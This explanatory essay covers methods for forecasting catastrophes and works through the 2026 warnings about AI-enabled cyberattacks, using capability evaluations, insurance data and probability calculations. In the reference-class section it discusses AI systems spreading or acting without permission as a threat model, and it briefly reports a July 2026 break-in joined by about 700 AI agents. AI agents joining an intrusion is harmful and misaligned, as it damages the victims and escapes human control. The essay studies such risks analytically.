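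No event on the list has happened since 1945. Steinhardt thinks better food production has probably reduced famine for good, but is less confident that the long peace between great powers will last. The quiet period doesn't prove that the rate has fallen, because at 2% a year there would still be a 19% chance of 81 years without such a disaster.

Steinhardt estimates a 0.2% chance per year of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years. No event since 1500 has been that deadly, so he extrapolated from smaller disasters, where an event ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. His list includes only two disasters in the past two thousand years that killed more than 10% of humanity, the sixth-century Plague of Justinian and the Black Death. Two events in two thousand years is about 0.1% a year, half his estimate.

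### Adding evidence about the case

Laplace illustrated his rule by calculating the probability that the sun would rise tomorrow from the number of times it had risen before. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than that. Likewise, a forecaster who knows something about how a predicted harm would occur should use that knowledge to adjust the base rate.

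The simplest way to add such knowledge is to use odds. A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The update is then one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose an independent laboratory reproduces the first step of the predicted harm. The forecaster thinks this would happen half the time if the claim were true and a tenth of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds rise from 1:49 to 5:49, which is a probability of 5/54, or about 9%.

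The claim is still probably false, although the evidence was good. The same evidence would have raised a starting probability from 8% to 31%, or from Mazur's 58% to 87%. People who agree completely about a new experiment can still disagree about the danger because they started from different reference classes.

People often forget that the ratio depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. An impressive demonstration is weaker support for a warning than it may seem, because companies give impressive demonstrations of many harmless products too. If 90% of true warnings follow such a demonstration and 60% of false ones do, the ratio is only 1.5, which raises a probability of 2% to about 3%.

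Forecasters can also easily count evidence twice. A second, independent result with a ratio of 5 would raise the 9% to 34%, but a second newspaper article about the first result adds no evidence. Similarly, a forecaster who puts a technology in a more dangerous class because it can copy itself should not multiply the odds again for the same reason.

### Joining probability and delay

A forecast with a date also has to include the delay. If *p* is the probability that an effect ever comes, and *F*(*T*) the probability that it arrives within *T* years if it does, then:

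P(effect within T years) = p × F(T)

With *p* at 9% and *F*(5) at 20%, the chance of seeing the effect within five years is 1.8%.

Estimating *F* and *p* requires different data. We can estimate *F*, but not *p*, from studies of successful technologies. Records of warnings help us estimate *p*, though they rarely include delays.

A forecaster should also choose an *F* that fits the effect. For a new invention like the 13 that Gross and colleagues studied, the chance of wide use within 32 years, *F*(32), would be about 50%. That figure would be a poor choice for a harm that one person could cause with equipment he already owns.

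### After some quiet years

Suppose *T* years have passed and nothing has happened. To see how far the forecaster should lower *p*, imagine 1,000 announcements that each have a 30% chance of coming true eventually, with half of the true ones doing so within *T* years. After *T* years, 150 have come true, 150 still will, and 700 never will. An announcement that hasn't come true yet is one of the remaining 850, so the chance that it still will is 150/850, or about 18%.

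In general:

P(effect still to come after T quiet years) = p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

The numerator is the probability that the effect is real but has not yet appeared. The denominator is the probability of *T* quiet years for any reason. Halfway through the range of plausible delays, the forecaster has lowered her estimate only from 30% to 18%. Early quiet years are therefore weak evidence against the effect when lags are long, though the same number of quiet years can be nearly decisive when lags are short.

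| If the effect is real, it usually takes | F(5) | Chance left after five quiet years, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 95% | 2% |
| About five years | 50% | 18% |
| Decades | 10% | 28% |

Two people can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same five years without either miscalculating, so it would help if they argued about the delay.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, derived the same formula from a search for a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, and is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. The searcher opens one drawer after another and finds nothing.

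| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With each empty drawer, the searcher should become less confident that the letter is in the desk but more hopeful about the next drawer. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves the puzzle with odds. The odds that the letter is not in the desk start at 1 to 4. Finding four drawers empty doubles those odds to 1 to 2, because that result is certain if the letter is elsewhere and only half as likely if it is in the desk.

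*Hope Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests treating each year without advanced AI as an empty drawer in a search for something that may not be there. Suppose advanced AI has a 30% chance of ever arriving, spread evenly over the next 40 years. After 20 years without it, the chance that it will ever arrive has fallen to 18%, but the chance that it will arrive in the following year has risen slightly, from 0.75% to 0.88%. So someone who worries more each year about the coming year isn't necessarily being stubborn.

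This rise depends on how the chance of arrival is spread over time. Unlike a desk, which has a last drawer, a technology may have no last possible date. If an effect, assuming it is real, had the same chance of arriving in each year that it hadn't yet arrived, the overall chance of seeing it in the next year would fall as years passed without it.

Many years without success are strong evidence against a forecast of quick success. *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's work with a discussion, gives an example that starts with a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence is impossible and an 80% chance that Laplace's rule describes its arrival. By 2020, the failures since 1956 have raised the 20% to more than 90%, because Laplace's rule made success likely within the first few years. If the chance of success had instead started at 1 in 100 a year,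 the 20% would have risen only to about 30%.

### Nobody records an extinction

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on the past systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers, because only survivors can examine the record. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* extends this argument to failed prophecies and suggests that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

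Their best-known example is a supervolcano. Suppose it has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption, and life survives on all of them. The other 50 have an eruption, and life survives on five. That leaves 55 planets with inhabitants who can look back, and only five of those planets, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true rate of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

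Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their estimates by 5.5. Dangerous planets have fewer survivors, so being alive is evidence that their planet is fairly safe. He argues that this cancels the bias, and that survivors with a long enough record can trust the rate they observe.

A calculation shows why. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, and geologists find one eruption in the past ten periods. The probability of exactly one eruption in ten periods is about 1% if the chance is 50% and about 39% if it is 10%. Life had to survive one eruption in either case, so the 10% chance of surviving it multiplies both figures and leaves their ratio unchanged. The geologists should favour the 10% rate by about 40 to 1, the same odds as if life had been certain to survive.

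Defenders of the correction reply that someone who tosses a coin could have seen any result, while nobody could have seen an extinction in their own past. Tegmark and Bostrom, whom Thomas quotes, argue that if intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to evolve, we would find ourselves on a planet that had escaped sterilising disasters for that long, however common they were. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who has studied Earth's history and could have seen an extinction here, because she would have survived any eruption on Earth. She would conclude that the risk is low. A human who knows the same history has almost exactly the same evidence, so it is hard to see why he should conclude anything else.

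His reply depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which he expects to remain controversial. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still accepts the bias, but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the time Earth should remain habitable by a factor of only 10 to 100, leaving at least millions of years.

Thomas seems to have the better argument, but even if he is right, the record isn't reassuring. If each of 50 announced extinctions had had a 10% chance of happening, humanity would have had only a 0.5% chance of surviving them all, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. At 2% each, the chance of survival would have been 36%, so the record can't rule out a 2% risk. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, it can't rule out a 10% risk either.

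Studying disasters that leave plenty of witnesses avoids most of the dispute. An event that kills 1% of humanity leaves 99% to record it, so survivorship hardly affects Steinhardt's count. But estimating the risk of extinction from such disasters requires extrapolation. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes an attempt to fit 111 types of statistical distribution to deaths in past wars, which gave astronomically low annual probabilities that war would cause extinction. A curve fitted this way can't account for a weapon or chain of events unlike any in the data. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* takes the stricter view that past events can't be used to quantify the most severe catastrophes, because none has ever happened.

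### Does AI belong in any past class?

The long historical record supports people who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies. None of the thousands of technologies invented so far has caused an accident that killed 1% of humanity. Most had admirers or critics who thought they were unlike anything before. If such a belief were enough to remove a technology from the reference class, forecasters could never use reference classes. Steinhardt, who is more worried about AI than most, agrees that being a new technology can't by itself raise something's risk far above the base rate.

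In the discussion of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, Ryan Briggs says that warnings about AI closely match messianic prophecies, recast in modern secular terms. Such prophecies have always failed, but they failed because the gods didn't come, which has no bearing on what software can do. The comparison is better evidence about the people who hear the warnings. If people are drawn to stories about the end of the world, such a story will be popular whether or not it is true, so a warning's popularity is little reason to believe it.

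Those who think AI is different can also appeal to history. Steinhardt found that the causes of past mass deaths and extinctions were either large from the start, such as changes in climate, or able to grow. Those that could grow either copied themselves, as germs and invasive species do, or were organised groups of people seeking land, resources or power. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers can train them to work together in large numbers. Hardly any earlier technology could do either. Steinhardt's count had given a 5% chance of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity within 25 years. Because AI could grow in these ways, he added 10 percentage points for it, a figure based on his own judgement.

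In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) considers several reference classes, including the arrival of a much more capable species. That class looks alarming. According to Steinhardt's figures, 79% of mammal species weighing over a tonne died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, probably in large part because humans hunted them. Losses of large mammals were 67% in Australasia and its neighbouring islands, but only 5% in the African region, where animals had evolved alongside humans.

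But this class contains little more than one example, humans. Most new predators don't exterminate their prey, because the prey adapt or the predators starve as the prey become scarce. Humans were unusual because they could eat something else. AI systems don't eat people, and they depend on people for chips and electricity. Their developers can also test and change them, a control that prey never had over human hunters. On the other hand, people can't evolve defences in a few years, and an AI system could do great harm just by competing for resources.

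The disagreement is largely about which resemblance matters. AI resembles earlier technologies in that companies make it, sell it and can withdraw it, but it also resembles a germ or an army in that it may spread or act without anyone's permission. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which about 700 AI agents joined, made the comparison to a germ or an army somewhat more plausible. If people had been able to stop every such system easily, year after year, the comparison to earlier technologies would have looked better.

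A forecaster who can't decide between the classes can average their rates. Suppose she gives 70% weight to a class with a rate of 2% and 30% to a class with a rate of 20%. The ordinary weighted average is 7.4%. Freitas Groff uses a weighted geometric mean, which raises each rate to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, giving 4.0%. Because the choice of average nearly halves the answer here, she should say which one she used. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas Groff replaces any zero with the next most extreme value.

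### Low probabilities and precautions

Even an unlikely harm can justify a precaution. Suppose a forecaster gives a harm that would cost £10 billion a 1.8% chance of happening within five years. The expected loss is 1.8% of £10 billion, or £180 million. A precaution that halves the risk would save £90 million on average, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that.

This method works less well as the predicted catastrophe approaches human extinction. In a Slate Star Codex review of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, Adam, the ancestor of all humanity, is considering a motorcycle race with Eve. The race is no more likely to kill them than anyone else, but a fatal crash would prevent everyone else from ever being born. Most people would tell Adam not to race. Yet if the loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance can seem to justify any precaution, and no historical record can distinguish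 one in a billion from one in a million. The decision then depends on the evidence for how the catastrophe would happen and on what else the precaution would require giving up.

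## A worked example: the 2026 warnings about AI and computer security

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. Some of the warnings around the announcement were about more frequent break-ins, and others were about a single attack with worldwide consequences. These warnings are a good test of the whole procedure because the milestone has a date, people have been attacking computers for decades, and we now have eight months of results.

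### What the model could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the AI model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Project Glasswing is also the name of the programme that gave the model to defenders first. It began with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

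Anthropic has an interest in making its model sound powerful, but the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested it too. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

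In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, so a rival had matched the April result within weeks.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they were small, nobody was defending them, and the models started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In terms of Narayanan's four stages, these results are strong evidence about invention but weak evidence about damage.

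### Two claims, with the missing parts added

On 5 May, Dario Amodei appeared on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase. According to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*, Amodei said the danger was "some enormous increase" in breaches and in the financial damage from ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. He thought Chinese models were six to twelve months behind Anthropic's, and that defenders had roughly that long to fix the flaws. Amodei guessed that other AI companies were only one to three months behind, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*.

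Amodei named a capability, a mechanism and a condition for the harm, which was that the flaws stayed open. But he gave no threshold, probability or final date. He was also describing a large number of ordinary attacks, while other people had one enormous attack in mind. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Axios journalists Allen and VandeHei that a world-shaking cyberattack in 2026 was "totally possible". The most extreme version is the BBC Science Focus title *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse*.

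These are different claims and need separate tests. None of the speakers supplied the numbers below.

| Claim | Measure and threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Many attacks | US insurers report at least 112,000 cyber claims in a year, twice the 2025 figure | The end of 2027 |
| One huge attack | A single attack, or a connected series, causes at least $10 billion of damage worldwide | Six months, two years and five years from 5 May 2026 |

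Anyone who sets a threshold in December 2026 already knows the autumn's figures, so both thresholds come from benchmarks that existed before April.

Neither claim requires proof that the attackers used AI. Investigators may never find out which tools a criminal used, and the bet between Rees and Pinker stalled over a similar question of cause. If AI makes attacks more common, their rate should rise above the historical one.

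A doubling of ordinary cyberattacks could cost far more than a single $10 billion attack, even if there was never a day when everyone agreed that a catastrophe had happened. Anthropic estimates in its announcement that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, though it acknowledges that the figure is hard to estimate. At that rate, ordinary cybercrime costs about $10 billion a week.

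### Quick to attack, slow to repair

The answers to most of the five questions about a new capability suggest a short lag here. A gang can attack without anyone else's cooperation, its victims are already connected to a network, and nobody has to build anything. The answer to the question about errors is less clear, because an attacker who sets off an alarm in a defended network may lose access to it.

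Restricted access is the first obstacle for attackers. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most of them, although GPT-5.5 shows that one company's restraint can hold back a capability only briefly. Models that anyone can download were further behind. According to Lawfare, they speed up expert attackers but can't yet carry out a whole campaign by themselves.

Defenders can use the same tools, and they had a head start, but they must also fix the flaws they find. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the developers of open-source software (free software, much of it maintained by volunteers), who had patched 75 of them. Some developers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own products moved faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

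A patch protects only the people who install it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that hospitals and public utilities often can't take their systems offline for updates, so some stay vulnerable for months or years. Publishing a patch also alerts attackers to the flaw. Like the electrification of factories, defence requires thousands of organisations to change how they work, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't. Dimon thought his bank, which has far more money and staff than most, would need "a year or so" to deal with the flaws in its applications.

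If the warning is right, most of the delay should come before attackers get comparable models. The damage could then follow within months.

### The record of huge attacks

Past years make a natural reference class for the single attack. The costliest incidents include:

| Incident | Year | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU worm | 2000 | $5–15 billion |
| Mydoom worm | 2004 | Up to $38 billion |
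| WannaCry ransomware | 2017 | $4–8 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | About $10 billion |
| Change Healthcare (United States) | 2024 | About $3 billion for its owner |
| Jaguar Land Rover (Britain) | 2025 | £1.9 billion |

NotPetya is the best-supported case of a cyberattack causing at least $10 billion in damage. Russian military intelligence aimed this malicious software at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck alone lost about $870 million. The $10 billion total is a White House estimate. The figures for the two older worms are much less reliable because they depend on guesses about lost working time.

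Counting only NotPetya gives one attack in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025, or about 4% a year. Including the two older worms raises the count to three, or about 12% a year. Laplace's rule, applied to NotPetya alone, gives 2/28, or about 7% a year, a convenient middle value.

### The record of predictions

People have been predicting a crippling cyberattack for at least 35 years. In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", and Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, used almost the same phrase in 2012. Neither gave a deadline, but three later predictions did, and those deadlines have passed.

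In late 2002 the research company IDC predicted that a cyberterrorist attack would cripple the internet for a day or two during 2003. That didn't happen. In 2014, 61% of the 1,642 experts surveyed by the Pew Research Center said that a major attack would have caused widespread harm to a nation by 2025, meaning many deaths or losses of tens of billions of dollars. The NotPetya attack happened within that period, but its worldwide cost was below that threshold. In January 2023 the World Economic Forum reported that 93% of the security leaders it surveyed thought a catastrophic cyber event was at least moderately likely within two years. The closest event was the July 2024 outage, which crashed about 8.5 million computers, but it was caused by a security company's faulty update, not an attack.

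None of the three predictions clearly came true as worded, so Laplace's rule gives 1/5, or 20%. If we use the $10 billion threshold instead, Pew's experts were right, and the estimate rises to 2/5, or 40%. The rule adds two imaginary cases, which affect the result here nearly as much as the three real ones, and a systematic search would surely find more predictions.

### The calculation

The class of past years needs three inputs. The first is the yearly chance *r* of a $10 billion attack before AI makes any difference. The second is a multiplier *m* for AI's effect on that chance. If *m* is 2, a year with capable models in attackers' hands is as dangerous as two ordinary years. If defenders gain more than attackers do, *m* is below 1. The third input is the time before *m* applies, set here at six months, the lower end of Amodei's estimate for Chinese models. Then:

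P(attack within T years) = 1 − (1 − r)^(0.5 + m(T − 0.5))

The exponent is the number of ordinary years that would carry the same danger as the period. With *r* at 7% and *m* at 2, five years carry the danger of 0.5 + 2 × 4.5 = 9.5 ordinary years, so the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.93^9.5, or 50%.

For this class of predictions, the calculation uses *p*, the chance that the predicted attack ever comes, and *F*(*T*), the chance that it comes within *T* years if it comes at all. The calculation sets *F* by judgement at 10% for six months, 50% for two years and 90% for five years, because attackers first need to get the models but could then move quickly.

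| Inputs | Six months | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, r = 4%, m = 1 | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Years, r = 12%, m = 1 | 6% | 23% | 47% |
| Years, r = 7%, m = 0.5 | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| Years, r = 7%, m = 2 | 4% | 22% | 50% |
| Years, r = 7%, m = 4 | 4% | 38% | 74% |
| Predictions, p = 20% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Predictions, p = 40% | 4% | 20% | 36% |

The answers range from 2% to 6% for six months, from 8% to 38% for two years, and from 18% to 74% for five years. A forecaster who wants a single estimate for each period could give the two classes equal weight and set *r* at 7%, *m* at 2 and *p* at 30%, which gives about 3%, 19% and 38%.

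The multiplier, *m*, has the largest effect. With *r* at 7%, raising *m* from 0.5 to 4 increases the five-year estimate from 18% to 74%. With *m* at 2, raising *r* from 4% to 12% increases it from 32% to 70%. But *m* is also the input with the least historical data. The AI Security Institute found that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, but nobody knows how to convert task length into numbers of attacks.

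The chance also depends on how large an attack counts as "world-shaking." Steinhardt assumed that a disaster ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. If the same holds for the cost of cyberattacks, *r* for a $100 billion attack is 0.7%. With *m* at 2, the five-year chance of such an attack is about 6%, compared with 50% for another attack on the scale of NotPetya.

### Attacks, losses and patches by December 2026

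The clearest change is in reports to insurers. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. Two fortnights are weak evidence of a trend, since a single breached supplier can affect dozens of clients at once. But The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers* (2026) reports a similar rise in Japan, where in October Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claims and Sompo two and a half times its recent average. The head of incident response at the consultancy Kroll told Hinton (2026), in *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*, that attacks had risen every month of the year. Kroll sells help with such attacks,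 so his account deserves less weight than the insurers' claims figures.

Attackers' use of flaws changed less, at least in the first half of the year. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck counted 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to have used, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45%, so attackers were using a smaller share of them. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concluded that the impact was "real but modest". However, his data end in June, less than three months after Anthropic's announcement and well before the autumn surge, and attackers often exploit a flaw long after its publication.

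Evidence about AI's role is mostly impressionistic. Recorded Future (2026) found that attackers in the first half of 2026 mainly used AI to support their existing methods and seldom to run whole attacks. In November, Marsh's head of cyber insurance for the United States and Canada thought AI was behind "a significant number" of recent incidents, but gave no figure.

Insurance prices and forecasts have changed less than public statements about the risk. Tokio Marine expects its cyber losses to stay within its plan for the year. In early October, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper. This is only slight evidence against the warning, because insurers set prices largely from past insurance claims and compete hard for customers.

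Defenders have made progress, but it is hard to measure. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and in October it opened its strongest models to qualifying security professionals. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's public ledger. Of 26,153 suspected flaws, the ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421. Claude had rated 91.5% of a sample as serious, but the software's maintainers agreed that only 51.3% were. The backlog therefore contains fewer serious flaws than Claude's ratings imply, but by either count, most of the suspected flaws were still not fixed two months before Amodei's shorter deadline.

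### Missing harm and missing measurement

If damage doesn't appear in the records, it may not have happened, or nobody may have counted it. The records disagree, which is the strongest sign that they have problems. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* listed 239 flaws that attackers were using, the US government's list had 82, and VulnCheck counted 495. The three use different rules and sources, so a forecaster should follow one list over time rather than compare them.

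Losses from AI are even harder to see. Managers ranked AI as the second-largest business risk in a 2026 survey by the insurer Allianz, yet AI wouldn't make the top 20 causes of loss in insurance claims, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Allianz attributes much of this gap to labelling, since insurers file many AI losses under cyber or product liability and most have no system for tracking them (Hinton, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, 2026). The AI cases Allianz has confirmed include faulty car safety systems and shareholder lawsuits, so they are weak evidence about hacking.

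This is a reason to distrust low figures for AI losses, but it can't fully explain them. A hospital that pays for a ransomware attack has a cyber loss whether or not anyone mentions AI. If total cyber losses had risen enormously, insurers would have noticed, at least among the firms they cover, but they cover few small firms. In a 2025 survey, only 8.8% of small and medium-sized Japanese businesses had cyber insurance, so a wave of attacks on the rest could go almost unrecorded.

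The records for the six months in the calculation, which ended on 5 November, are still incomplete, because the FBI publishes its totals for reported cybercrime the following year and the cost of a large attack can take months to add up. Even if the complete records show no $10 billion attack, the estimate should change little. With *p* at 30% and *F* at 10%, the chance that the predicted attack will ever come falls only to 28% after six months without one.

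Amodei's own warning, about many ordinary attacks, looks more likely to come true than it did in July. US insurers reported more than 56,000 cyber claims in 2025, 20% more than the year before. At that rate they would receive about 81,000 in 2027. Doubling the 2025 figure to 112,000 by then would take growth of about 41% a year. The October reports from Marsh and the Japanese insurers showed growth well above that pace, but the surge may fade, and American claims may not follow Japanese ones. The chance that the warning comes true by the end of 2027 is perhaps 40%.

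### Evidence that would change the forecast

The AI Security Institute plans to test models on networks with active defenders. If models broke into those networks as often as they finished the undefended ones, an *m* of 4 would look much more reasonable. If they nearly always failed, it would make sense to bring *m* closer to 1. With *m* at 1 and *r* at 7%, the five-year chance is 30%. Insurers could help by publishing claims per insured company, because total claims also rise when more companies buy cover.

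A single $10 billion attack by the end of 2027 would be limited evidence that AI had raised the risk, since NotPetya happened without modern AI and another attack of that size could too. The record would then contain two such attacks in 28 years, and Laplace's rule would raise *r* from 7% to 10%. Attacks in two successive years would be harder to attribute to chance. The probability of that is about 0.5% if the annual risk is 7%, but about 6%, or roughly 13 times as high, if the annual risk is 25%, as an *m* of 4 implies.
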